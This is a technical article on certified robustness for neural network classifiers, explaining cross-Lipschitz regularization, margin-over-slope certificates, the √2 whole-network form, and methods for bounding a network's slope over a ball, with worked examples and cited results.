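# Cross-Lipschitz and curvature regularization for certified robustness

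## What a robustness certificate says, and the mathematics it needs

Cross-Lipschitz regularization and curvature regularization add a penalty to the training objective of a classifier, usually a neural network, so that its predictions provably stay the same under small changes to the input. The cross-Lipschitz penalty discourages differences between class scores that change steeply with the input, and the curvature penalty discourages slopes that change quickly from one input to the next. When both quantities are small, an input has to move a long way before another class can score higher than the predicted one, and a short calculation gives a robustness certificate, which is a distance within which the prediction provably cannot change.

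Interest in proofs grew out of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, often invisibly, so that a classifier gets them wrong. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, trace the study of these examples to two groups working independently. Biggio and colleagues used them to evade support vector machines and neural networks, and Szegedy and colleagues found the same fragility in deep image classifiers. Researchers have since proposed many defences based on tests against known attacks, but better attacks have weakened them one after another. A certificate avoids this problem because it covers every perturbation up to a stated size, including those from attacks nobody has invented yet.

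### Scores, margins and perturbations

A classifier with $K$ classes computes $K$ scores, or logits, $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$ for an input $x$. For an image, $x$ is the list of pixel values. The predicted class $c$ is the one with the largest score. The logit difference between $c$ and another class $j$ is

$$g_j(x) = f_c(x) - f_j(x),$$

which stays positive for as long as $c$ beats $j$. The smallest logit difference is the margin, the lead over the runner-up. If a network scores a picture 4.1 for "cat", 2.6 for "fox" and 0.3 for "truck", the logit differences are 1.5 and 3.8 and the margin is 1.5.

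An adversarial perturbation is a vector $\delta$ that, added to $x$, costs class $c$ its lead. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, the paper that introduced cross-Lipschitz regularization, write the search for the smallest one as

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{l \neq c} f_l(x+\delta) \geq f_c(x+\delta), \quad x + \delta \in C,$$

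where $C$ is the set of valid inputs, for instance images whose pixels lie between 0 and 1. For a neural network this problem is typically non-convex and intractable, so most of the field works with bounds on the answer.

The symbol $\|\delta\|_p$ stands for the size of the perturbation, which can be measured in different ways. The 2-norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the maximum norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. For $\delta = (0.3, -0.4, 0)$ the 2-norm is $\sqrt{0.09 + 0.16} = 0.5$ and the maximum norm is 0.4. The two can differ much more when there are many coordinates, so interpreting a radius requires knowing which norm was used. An image from MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. Changing every pixel by 0.1 gives a perturbation with maximum norm 0.1 and 2-norm 2.8, whereas turning a single pixel from black to white gives 1 in both norms.

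### Slope and curvature

The gradient $\nabla g(x)$ collects the slopes of $g$ along each coordinate, and a small step $\delta$ changes $g$ by roughly the inner product $\langle \nabla g(x), \delta \rangle$. For a certificate one needs the worst case over all steps of a given size. Hölder's inequality supplies it:

$$|\langle v, \delta \rangle| \leq \|v\|_q \, \|\delta\|_p, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

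The $q$-norm here is the dual norm, which measures gradients when the $p$-norm measures perturbations. The 2-norm is its own dual, and the dual of the maximum norm is the 1-norm, the sum of absolute values. If the gradient is $(3, -4)$, a step of 2-norm 0.1 can change the function by at most $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$. A step of maximum norm 0.1 can move both coordinates by 0.1, so it can change the function by $0.1 \times (3 + 4) = 0.7$.

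The global Lipschitz constant of a function $g$ is the smallest number $L$ with $|g(x) - g(y)| \leq L \|x - y\|_p$ for all pairs of inputs. For the functions in question, it equals the largest value of $\|\nabla g\|_q$ over all inputs. Restricting the inputs to a region gives a local constant, which can be far smaller. For example, $\tanh(10x)$ rises from almost $-1$ to almost $1$ in a narrow band around zero, where its slope reaches 10, so its global constant is 10. Within 0.5 of $x = 1$, however, the slope never exceeds 0.002. Hein and Andriushchenko expect good classifiers to behave similarly, with large, nearly constant regions and sharp transitions between classes, so they use the local cross-Lipschitz constant, which is the largest gradient norm of a logit difference within a ball around the input.

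Curvature is the rate at which the gradient itself changes. For a twice differentiable function the Hessian, the matrix of second partial derivatives, records it. The function $3x_1 + x_2^2$ has gradient $(3, 2x_2)$ and a Hessian with 0 and 2 on the diagonal. Walking along the first coordinate leaves the gradient alone, while walking a distance $t$ along the second changes it by $2t$. Those two rates are the eigenvalues of the Hessian. A curvature bound is a number $K$ that their absolute values never exceed, and it implies

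$$\|\nabla g(x) - \nabla g(y)\|_2 \leq K \|x - y\|_2.$$

In the example $K = 2$, and for any linear function $K = 0$. (The letter also counts classes above, but the context always tells them apart.)

### The certificate, the true distance and the attack radius

Every input has a true distance to the decision boundary, the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the prediction. Papers also call it the minimum adversarial distortion or the critical $\varepsilon$. A certificate is a proven lower bound on it. An attack radius, the size of some perturbation that does change the prediction, is an upper bound:

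$$\text{certificate} \;\leq\; \text{true distance} \;\leq\; \text{attack radius}.$$

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, call a radius sound if no perturbation within it changes the label, and complete if every larger radius includes a perturbation that does. A certificate must be sound but need not be complete, and few methods achieve completeness.

Linear classifiers do deliver it. Let two classes have the scores

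$$f_1(x) = 4x_1 + x_2, \qquad f_2(x) = x_1 + 5x_2.$$

At $x = (3, 1)$ the scores are 13 and 8, so the classifier predicts class 1 with a margin of 5. The logit difference is $g(x) = 3x_1 - 4x_2$. Its gradient is the weight difference $(3, -4)$ at every input, with 2-norm 5. By Hölder's inequality, a perturbation $\delta$ lowers $g$ by at most $5\|\delta\|_2$, so the certificate is $5/5 = 1$: no perturbation shorter than 1 can change the prediction. The perturbation $\delta = (-0.6, 0.8)$ points directly against the gradient and has length exactly 1. It moves the input to $(2.4, 1.8)$, where both scores are 11.4, and any further step in the same direction changes the prediction to class 2. The true distance to the decision boundary is therefore at most 1, and since the certificate shows it is at least 1, it equals 1.

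In the maximum norm the same margin gives $5/7 \approx 0.71$, because the dual norm of $(3, -4)$ is 7, and shifting both coordinates by 5/7 in the right directions again produces a tie. With more than two classes, the certificate is the smallest of these ratios over all the other classes. The class that gives the smallest ratio need not be the runner-up in score, since a larger score difference can shrink to zero over a shorter distance if it is steeper.

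The margin must be divided by the slope because multiplying both scores above by ten raises the margin to 50 without moving the boundary. Brau and colleagues show on a real network that the margin alone does not give the distance to the boundary. Around one photograph from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images, a standard ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a 2-norm distance of about 0.07. A network with a controlled Lipschitz constant had a certificate of about 0.24 at the same image.

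For a nonlinear network the gradient changes along the way, so a certificate must bound it over a whole ball, not just at the input. The certified distance, the true distance and the distance found by an attack can then differ, and small networks, where the true distance is computable, give an idea of how much. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, took an MNIST network with 24 neurons in each of three layers and looked for the nearest input with a chosen wrong label. In the 38 of 90 searches that finished, a strong attack needed an average perturbation of 0.042 in the maximum norm, against a proven minimum of 0.038. In many instances, though, the true minimum was 30 or 40% below the best attack. Certified lower bounds of the time were much further from the true distance. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural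 Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, found that the best one on their small MNIST networks was less than half the true distance in the maximum norm. A good attack can therefore estimate a network's robustness better than a certificate, even though only the certificate is a proof.

### Certification, verification and certified accuracy

A certification method takes an input and returns a radius, whereas a verifier takes an input and a radius $\varepsilon$ and tries to determine whether the prediction can change within that radius. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) explains that a complete verifier computes the smallest logit differences over the ball exactly, while an incomplete one computes a lower bound with less computation. If the lower bound is positive, the prediction is safe, but a negative bound is inconclusive because the network may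 be vulnerable or the bound may be loose. Given enough time, a complete verifier always finds a proof or a counterexample, but this can take very long because the problem is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units (which output the larger of zero and their input).

One can turn a verifier into a certification method by running it at different radii to search for the largest safe one. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, did this with complete verifiers for a range of networks. It worked well on fully connected MNIST classifiers, but convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on a traffic-sign dataset required too much computation to give dependable results. Lipschitz certificates require far less computation. Once the constant is known, a single run of the network gives the margin, and dividing the margin by the constant gives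 a certified radius. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote, also yields certificates, but these hold only with high probability.

To evaluate a whole classifier, researchers usually fix a radius and report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and whose certificate is at least that radius. This is a lower bound on robust accuracy, which is the same share computed with the true distance to the decision boundary instead of the certificate. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound. Tjeng and colleagues compared these measures for an MNIST network trained to withstand perturbations of 0.1 in the maximum norm. Its ordinary accuracy was 98.11%, its accuracy under attack was 95.89%, and its exact robust accuracy was 95.62%. An earlier certification method had proved 94.18%. For a network of the same design trained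 for a radius of 0.4, accuracy under attack was 60.78%, exact robust accuracy was 51.02%, and the earlier method had proved 37.51%. Certified accuracy alone therefore isn't enough to tell whether a low value comes from a weak network or a weak proof.

Bosman and colleagues object to scoring robustness at a single radius. Someone has to choose the radius in advance, often without knowing what level of perturbation is acceptable, and two networks with equal scores can differ widely in how far beyond that radius their inputs can move before the prediction changes. They prefer to report the distribution of true distances to the decision boundary over many inputs. Certified radii can be reported the same way, which takes little computation when each certificate is quick to compute.

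### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the network misclassifies an image, the certificate guarantees only that it gives the same wrong prediction throughout the neighbourhood. Certified accuracy excludes such cases by using the test labels, but a deployed system has no labels to check against.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, build on this point to argue that certified robustness does not yet imply model security. In their extreme case, a classifier that gives every input the same answer with the same confidence certifies everything and is useless. More worrying in practice, an input that an attacker has already altered can also have a certificate. In the linear example above, if the attacker moves $(3, 1)$ to $(1.8, 2.6)$, the scores become 9.8 and 14.8. Class 2 then wins with a margin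 of 5, and the altered input has a certificate of 1, the same as the original's.

However, the attacker had to move the input by 2 to achieve this. If the original had been within 1 of the altered point, the certificate at the altered point would have guaranteed that both had the same label. An altered input whose label has changed always lies farther from its original than its own certified radius. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes the standard use of certificates, which relies on this fact. The system tests each incoming input, perturbed or not, at a fixed radius, then uses the prediction if the input passes and abstains if it fails. This procedure is sound against attackers who stay within the radius, but Cullen and colleagues are right that real attackers are not bound by that limit.

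An attacker also need not use the certificate's norm. In $d$ dimensions, a 2-norm certificate of $r$ guarantees safety in the maximum norm only up to $r/\sqrt{d}$. On MNIST, a respectable 2-norm radius of 1.58 therefore guarantees a maximum-norm radius of only 0.056. A maximum-norm certificate of $r$, however, covers every perturbation with 2-norm up to $r$. Rotating or shifting an image may leave its content obvious to a person but still move it outside any of these certified balls.

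Bugs in a certifier's code can also make its certificates wrong. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer while doubling those in its last. This barely affects the true Lipschitz constants, but it triggered a bug in a published certifier, which computed constants that were far too small and reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a 2-norm radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues then found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images. Even when the formulas are correct, floating-point rounding can push a computed radius just above the true one, as Jin and colleagues demonstrated with working attacks. A successful attack within a certified radius proves the certificate wrong, so running attacks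 against certified inputs is an easy way to catch a broken certifier.

Cullen and colleagues warn of "security theater", in which the word "guarantee" makes users feel safe enough to neglect other protections. They acknowledge the objection that a partial guarantee is better than none, but answer that a false sense of safety can do more harm than the guarantee does good. This is a claim about how people behave, and they offer no measurements to support it. Their advice to show the radii only to people with trusted access to the model is easier to accept, since an attacker who can read the radii knows where not to search.

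## The first-order certificate: margin divided by local slope

The linear example divided the margin by a slope that was the same at every input. For nonlinear classifiers, Theorem 2.1 of Hein and Andriushchenko divides the margin by the largest slope in a ball around the input. The certificate is called first-order because it uses only first derivatives.

### The theorem and its proof

Take a classifier whose scores are continuously differentiable, and let $c$ be the class it predicts at $x$. Write $B_p(x,R)$ for the ball of all inputs within $p$-norm distance $R$ of $x$. For each rival class $j$, the local cross-Lipschitz constant is

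$$L_j(R) = \max_{y \in B_p(x,R)} \|\nabla g_j(y)\|_q .$$

According to the theorem, the prediction stays the same for every perturbation smaller than

$$\alpha = \max_{R>0}\, \min\left\{ R,\; \min_{j \neq c} \frac{g_j(x)}{L_j(R)} \right\}.$$

The proof follows the straight line from $x$ to $x+\delta$. A fraction $t$ of the way along, the input is $x+t\delta$, and the logit difference is changing at the rate $\langle \nabla g_j(x+t\delta), \delta\rangle$. Adding up these rates gives the total change:

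$$g_j(x+\delta) = g_j(x) + \int_0^1 \langle \nabla g_j(x+t\delta), \delta \rangle \, dt.$$

Class $j$ catches up with class $c$ only if the left side falls to zero or below, which means that the integral has to cancel the whole of the initial lead $g_j(x)$. Hölder's inequality limits how fast the lead can shrink at each point of the line, so any $\delta$ that lets class $j$ catch up must satisfy

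$$g_j(x) \leq \|\delta\|_p \int_0^1 \|\nabla g_j(x+t\delta)\|_q \, dt.$$

The integral on the right is the average slope along the line. It depends on the direction of $\delta$, which the attacker chooses, so the proof needs a number that covers every direction at once. If $\delta$ is no longer than $R$, the whole line lies inside the ball, and the average slope along it cannot exceed the largest slope in the ball. Therefore

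$$\|\delta\|_p \geq \frac{g_j(x)}{L_j(R)}.$$

This last step assumed that $\delta$ is no longer than $R$. A perturbation that changes the prediction to $j$ is therefore either longer than $R$ or at least as long as the ratio, so the smaller of $R$ and the ratio is a safe distance. The attacker may aim for any class, so the certificate uses the smallest ratio over all $j$. The argument holds for every $R$, so the defender can pick the $R$ that gives the largest safe distance.

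Hein and Andriushchenko state the theorem for perturbations up to and including $\alpha$, but a perturbation of length exactly $\alpha$ can produce a tie, as the linear example showed. *RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) avoids this problem by stating the certificate with a strict inequality.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gives a shorter proof. If $L_j$ is a Lipschitz constant of $g_j$, then by definition $g_j(x+\delta) \geq g_j(x) - L_j\|\delta\|_p$, and the right side is positive as long as $\|\delta\|_p$ is below $g_j(x)/L_j$. In one dimension, the graph of $g_j$ stays inside a double cone with its tip at $(x, g_j(x))$ and sides of slope $\pm L_j$. The certificate is the distance from $x$ at which the lower side of the cone reaches zero.

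This version does not need a gradient at every point, so Weng and colleagues could use one-sided directional derivatives to extend the result to ReLU networks. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. The original theorem excludes such networks, and Hein and Andriushchenko ran their experiments with a smooth approximation of ReLU. The longer proof is still useful because the average slope appears in it explicitly, so readers can see what is lost by replacing it with the maximum.

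### Choosing the radius of the ball

Enlarging the ball can't lower its maximum slope, so $L_j(R)$ never falls as $R$ grows and the ratio $g_j(x)/L_j(R)$ never rises. The certificate also can't extend beyond the ball. A small $R$ therefore limits the certificate even if the ratio is large, while a large $R$ lowers the ratio by including steep regions that no short perturbation could reach. The best choice is the $R$ that equals the ratio.

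Suppose a two-class classifier has a margin of 1 at some input, the slope of its logit difference is 0.5 there, and this slope never exceeds 2 anywhere. Dividing the margin by the slope at the input gives 2, but this is not a valid certificate because the slope may rise away from the input. Dividing by the global bound gives a valid certificate of 0.5. Suppose we can also prove that the slope within distance $R$ of the input is at most $0.5 + R$. This bound is tighter than the global bound until $R = 1.5$, where the two are equal.

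| $R$ | Slope limit in the ball | Margin divided by limit | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.78 | 1.28 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The two numbers are equal when $R = 1/(0.5+R)$, or $R(0.5+R) = 1$. The positive solution is $R = (-0.5+\sqrt{4.25})/2 \approx 0.78$, so using local information raises the certificate by more than half.

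A real network has no such formula to solve, so Hein and Andriushchenko find the crossing point by binary search, trying a larger ball if the ratio exceeds $R$ and a smaller one otherwise. Each trial needs a new slope bound. Certified accuracy at a fixed radius $\varepsilon$ needs only one bound, because setting $R = \varepsilon$ and checking that $g_j(x) > \varepsilon L_j(\varepsilon)$ for every rival class is enough. With a global constant, no search is needed because the slope bound is the same for every ball.

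The benefit of a local constant depends on the network and the size of the ball. In Hein and Andriushchenko's networks with one hidden layer, the certificate from a global bound averaged 0.69 times the local one for an MNIST network without regularization, and 0.13 times for a CIFAR-10 network trained with dropout. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes slope bounds for a deeper network over progressively smaller regions. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a global bound of about $3.07 \times 10^{10}$. The local bounds from two of the paper's three algorithms drop sharply once the radius reaches 1/25 and 1/125 respectively, and then approach the gradient norm at the centre. No valid bound can be lower than that norm, because every ball contains its centre. For large regions, the local bound is close to the global constant, so the extra computation improves the bound little.

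If pixels must lie between 0 and 1, the maximum only needs to cover the valid images in the ball, which can lower the slope limit further. The proof still works because every point on the line segment between two valid images is also a valid image.

### Why the slope of the difference matters

One could try to control the slope of each class's score separately. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|\nabla f_c(y) - \nabla f_j(y)\|_q \leq \|\nabla f_c(y)\|_q + \|\nabla f_j(y)\|_q ,$$

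so if both scores change slowly, their difference does too. The converse fails. Adding the same function $h(x)$ to every score changes no prediction and moves no decision boundary, yet it can make every separate slope as large as one likes.

The linear classifier from the previous section had the scores $4x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 + 5x_2$, whose gradients have 2-norms of about 4.1 and 5.1. Adding $10x_1$ to both gives $14x_1 + x_2$ and $11x_1 + 5x_2$, with gradient norms of about 14.0 and 12.1. The logit difference is $3x_1 - 4x_2$ in both cases, with slope 5. A certificate based on the separate slopes would shrink to about a third of its size, although the classifier makes the same decisions.

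Training does not remove such a shared component by itself. The usual objective for classifiers, the cross-entropy loss, depends on the scores only through their differences:

$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_{k \neq y} e^{f_k(x) - f_y(x)}\Big),$$

where $y$ is the correct class. Adding $h$ to every score leaves this loss unchanged. Hein and Andriushchenko wanted a penalty with the same freedom, and for this reason their regularizer acts on differences of gradients. Earlier proposals had limited the global Lipschitz constant of each score, which also restricts functions that have no effect on robustness.

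### The √2 form for a whole network

Many later papers use a certificate that needs only one constant for the whole network. Treat the scores as a single vector $f(x)$, and suppose that $\|f(x) - f(y)\|_2 \leq L\|x-y\|_2$ for all inputs. A perturbation $\delta$ may lower the score of class $c$ by some amount $a$ and raise the score of class $j$ by some amount $b$. The Lipschitz condition forces $a^2 + b^2 \leq L^2\|\delta\|_2^2$, while the lead of $c$ over $j$ shrinks by $a + b$. For a given sum of squares, $a+b$ is largest when the two are equal, at $L\|\delta\|_2/\sqrt{2}$ each. The lead therefore shrinks by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\|\delta\|_2$, and the prediction is safe as long as

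$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

This is Proposition 1 of *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018). *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the general version, in which $2^{1-1/p}$ replaces $\sqrt{2}$ when the $p$-norm measures both inputs and scores. The factor is 2 in the maximum norm, because both scores can change by the full $L\|\delta\|_\infty$ at once, and 1 in the 1-norm, because the sizes of the two changes add up to at most $L\|\delta\|_1$.

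This certificate can be looser than the pairwise one, which divides each logit difference by its own Lipschitz constant. The two agree only if the network can reach its full stretch $L$ while moving the scores of $c$ and $j$ by equal and opposite amounts. If part of $L$ comes from the scores moving together, the certificate is unnecessarily small. The table gives the 2-norm certificates for the linear classifier at $(3,1)$, where the margin is 5 and the true distance is 1.

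| Slope limit used | Original scores | $10x_1$ added to both | Average score subtracted from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the difference | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $\sqrt{2}\,L$ | 0.63 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Sum of separate slopes | 0.54 | 0.19 | 1.00 |

Subtracting the average score leaves two scores that are exact opposites, and all the certificates become exact. With more classes, subtracting the average never raises $L$, but it no longer closes the gap between the $\sqrt{2}$ form and the pairwise certificate, because one constant has to cover every class. Suppose the classifier has a third class with the score $-20x_1$. At $(3,1)$ this score is $-60$, far below the other two, and the pairwise certificate against it is about 3.0, so the overall pairwise certificate remains 1. The $\sqrt{2}$ form drops to 0.17, or 0.19 after subtracting the average, because the steep third score dominates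 $L$.

For a deep network, the pairwise form adds almost no computation. Tsuzuku and colleagues bound the Lipschitz constant of everything before the last linear layer by $L_{\text{sub}}$. If $w_c$ and $w_j$ are the rows of the last weight matrix $W$ for the two classes, then $g_j$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L_{\text{sub}}\|w_c - w_j\|_2$. The single constant for the whole network is $L_{\text{sub}}\|W\|_2$, where $\|W\|_2$ is the spectral norm. Since $\|w_c - w_j\|_2$ is at most $\sqrt{2}\|W\|_2$, the pairwise version is always at least as good, and Tsuzuku and colleagues use it for their reported certificates. It helps most when the two classes have similar weight rows.

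*Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) uses the pairwise constants to test robustness at a fixed radius $\varepsilon$. The test raises each rival's score by $\varepsilon$ times its pairwise constant and checks whether the predicted class still leads. The same calculation can certify the weaker property that the set of the $k$ highest-scoring classes stays the same, with only the classes outside the set counted as rivals.

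### Where slack enters

The proof gives away some of the true distance at three points. The first is the replacement of the average slope by the largest. In the worked example, a path of length 0.78 starts where the slope is 0.5 and only reaches the limit of 1.28 at its end, yet the certificate assumes 1.28 for the whole way. Zhang and colleagues recover part of this loss with the inequality

$$|g_j(x+\delta) - g_j(x)| \leq \int_0^R L_j(t)\,dt \leq R\,L_j(R), \qquad \|\delta\|_p \leq R.$$

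At each distance along the path, the integral uses only the slope bound for the ball of that radius. In practice they divide $R$ into intervals (30 in their experiments) and bound the slope over each of the nested balls, so the computation grows with the number of intervals. In the example, two equal intervals raise the certificate from 0.78 to 0.87. The exact integral would give 1, the same value that the second-order certificate gets from a curvature bound.

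Hölder's inequality is another source of slack, because it assumes the worst direction at every point. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) explains why this is reasonable at a single point. An attacker can align the perturbation with the gradient so that the effects of all the coordinates add up, whereas under random noise they would mostly cancel. In 784 dimensions, a random step typically changes a linear function by about 1/28 as much as the best-aligned step of the same 2-norm. But the attacker has to choose one $\delta$ for the whole line. If the gradient is $(3,-4)$ at the start and has turned to $(4,3)$ by the end, Hölder's inequality bounds the rate of change by 5 per unit of length at both points. The two gradients are perpendicular, so for a step aligned with the first, the rate of change at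 the end is zero.

The remaining loss comes from computation. The theorem divides by the true maximum of the slope over a ball, which is intractable to compute for all but small networks. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof that finding the largest 1-norm of the gradient is NP-complete even for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Bounding methods return an upper bound on the maximum slope, and the certified radius shrinks in proportion. An estimate from sampled gradients would usually be closer to the maximum, but it can fall below it, and then the resulting radius is not a certificate.

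For a linear classifier, all three losses vanish. The gradient is the same everywhere, so its average equals its maximum, and a single perturbation can stay aligned with it along the whole line. The slope is $\|w_c - w_j\|_q$, which can be computed exactly, and the choice of $R$ has no effect because the slope limit is the same for every ball. The only remaining gap comes from limits on valid inputs. If the shortest perturbation would push a pixel below 0 or above 1, the true distance within the valid set may be larger than the certificate. The theorem is also exact for a ReLU network if the ball of radius $\alpha$ fits inside a region where no unit switches on or off, since the network is linear there.

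The certificate is also exact for some nonlinear classifiers. Brau and colleagues describe signed distance classifiers, which have two classes and a logit difference whose gradient has 2-norm 1 near the boundary. One example is the logit difference $2 - \|x\|_2$, whose boundary is a circle of radius 2. At any point inside the circle, the margin equals the distance to the boundary.

Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how much each kind of slack matters, using a small convolutional network for 28-by-28-pixel images. Without regularization, the median certificate was 0.012 and the median attack radius was 0.97. They split this gap into three ratios, using the largest gradients they could find to estimate the true constants. Replacing the proven global bound with the estimated global constant would make the certificate about 40 times larger. Using the local constant instead would enlarge it only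 a further 1.13 times, and the attack radius was another 1.82 times larger. That last factor includes the losses from average slope and direction, and any failure of the attack to find the shortest perturbation.

The split is approximate, but it attributes most of the looseness to the slope bound and little to the theorem. The gain from the local constant is small here, whereas Hein and Andriushchenko found large differences because they compared proven bounds. A bound can become much tighter in a small ball even if the true maximum slope hardly changes. When Tsuzuku and colleagues built the certificate into the training loss, the three ratios fell to 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15. The median certificate rose to 1.02, slightly above the median attack radius of the unregularized network.

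## Bounding the slope of a network over a ball

A ReLU network is linear wherever the same units stay on, so its largest slope in a ball is the largest among the on-off patterns that occur there. A network with 300 units has up to $2^{300}$ patterns, about $10^{90}$, and finding which ones occur is itself hard. Computing the maximum exactly is therefore intractable. Luo and colleagues cite a proof that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a good approximation either, unless the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture, is false. LipMIP uses integer programming to find exact Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks in the 1-norm and the maximum norm, but its running time can grow exponentially with network size.

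A certificate needs only an upper bound on the slope. The methods below differ in how far their bound exceeds the true maximum slope and in how much computation they take.

### One hidden layer

Hein and Andriushchenko derived a bound for networks with one hidden layer and perturbations measured in the 2-norm (their Proposition 2.2). Let $u_r$ be the input weights of hidden unit $r$, let $\sigma$ be the activation function, and let $a_r = w_{cr} - w_{jr}$ be the difference between the unit's output weights for classes $c$ and $j$. Then

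$$g_j(y) = \sum_r a_r\, \sigma(\langle u_r, y\rangle), \qquad \nabla g_j(y) = \sum_r a_r\, s_r(y)\, u_r,$$

where $s_r(y) = \sigma'(\langle u_r, y\rangle)$ is the slope of the activation function at unit $r$. Squaring the norm of the gradient gives a sum over pairs of units:

$$\|\nabla g_j(y)\|_2^2 = \sum_{r,m} \beta_{rm}\, s_r(y)\, s_m(y), \qquad \beta_{rm} = a_r a_m \langle u_r, u_m\rangle.$$

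The coefficients $\beta_{rm}$ depend only on the weights, so only the activation slopes change as $y$ moves through the ball. Within distance $R$ of $x$, the input to unit $r$ changes by at most $R\|u_r\|_2$. The proposition assumes that $\sigma'$ is an increasing function, as it is for the smooth version of ReLU in the paper's experiments. Each activation slope then lies between

$$s_r^- = \sigma'(\langle u_r, x\rangle - R\|u_r\|_2) \quad\text{and}\quad s_r^+ = \sigma'(\langle u_r, x\rangle + R\|u_r\|_2).$$

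Pairs with a positive coefficient contribute most when both slopes are as large as possible, and pairs with a negative coefficient subtract least when both are as small as possible. Hence

$$\max_{y \in B_2(x,R)} \|\nabla g_j(y)\|_2 \leq \Big[\sum_{r,m} \max\{\beta_{rm},0\}\, s_r^+ s_m^+ + \min\{\beta_{rm},0\}\, s_r^- s_m^-\Big]^{1/2}.$$

The right side grows with $R$. (The paper describes it as decreasing, which is a slip.)

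If two hidden units have input weights $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ and output weight differences 2 and $-1$, the squared slope is $4s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2.4\,s_1 s_2$. If $s_1$ lies between 0.5 and 0.9 over the ball, and $s_2$ between 0.2 and 0.6, the bound is $\sqrt{3.24 + 0.36 - 0.24} \approx 1.83$. No pair of values in these ranges produces a slope above 1.69. The bound is higher because it uses $s_1 = 0.9$ in the first term and $s_1 = 0.5$ in the last, although $s_1$ has only one value at any given input.

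The same paper treats classifiers with a Gaussian kernel, whose scores are weighted sums of $e^{-\gamma\|y - x_r\|_2^2}$ over the training points $x_r$ (Proposition 2.1). The squared slope is again a sum over pairs, but in each term both the inner product $\langle y - x_r, y - x_s\rangle$ and a Gaussian factor now change with $y$. For a given pair, both depend only on the distance from $y$ to the midpoint between the two training points. The inner product rises with this distance and the Gaussian factor falls. Proposition 2.1 bounds them separately, so for many pairs it multiplies the inner product at the point of the ball farthest from the midpoint by the Gaussian factor at the nearest point. This makes the kernel bound looser than the network bound, where the inner products are fixed numbers.

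The number of pairs adds to the problem. MNIST's 60,000 training images form 3.6 billion pairs, each with its own worst case, whereas 1,024 hidden units form about a million pairs. Computing the kernel guarantees took so long that Hein and Andriushchenko could do it only for their best parameter settings. The guarantees were weaker than those for neural networks, and they think the loose bound is the most likely reason.

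The network bound is impractical for deep networks. With a second hidden layer, the gradient has a term for every path from a first-layer unit through a second-layer unit to the output. Two layers of 1,024 units give about a million such paths, so the gradient's squared norm sums over about $10^{12}$ pairs of paths. Each further layer of this width multiplies the number of pairs by about a million.

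Where the local bound is practical to compute, it is clearly better than a global one. Let $U$ be the matrix whose rows are the $u_r$. The slope of $\sigma$ never exceeds 1, so the hidden layer stretches distances by at most the spectral norm $\|U\|_2$, and the slope of $g_j$ is at most $\|w_c - w_j\|_2\,\|U\|_2$ everywhere. In the example with two units, this global bound is 2.83. The table shows the average ratio of the global guarantee to the local one on test images, for networks that Hein and Andriushchenko trained in different ways. Weight decay penalizes large weights, and dropout switches off random units during training.

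| Regularization | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Dropout | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Weight decay | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The paper says local guarantees are up to eight times better, based on the ratio of 0.13 for dropout on CIFAR-10 ($1/0.13 \approx 7.7$). On MNIST the gap is largest for the cross-Lipschitz penalty, at almost five times, probably because the penalty acts on gradients at the training points, where large weights can cancel, while the global bound depends only on the sizes of the weights. Hein and Andriushchenko expected global bounds to be too coarse for deep networks, because they are already this loose with a single hidden layer.

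### Multiplying the constants of the layers

For a network with weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_N$ and activation slopes between 0 and 1, the same reasoning gives the layer-product bound

$$L \leq \|W_N\|_2 \cdots \|W_2\|_2\, \|W_1\|_2 .$$

The product of the layers' spectral norms takes so little computation that a training program can update it at every step. The usual way to find each norm is power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector settles on the direction that the matrix stretches most. This estimate approaches the spectral norm from below, so a certifier that stops too early gets an invalid bound.

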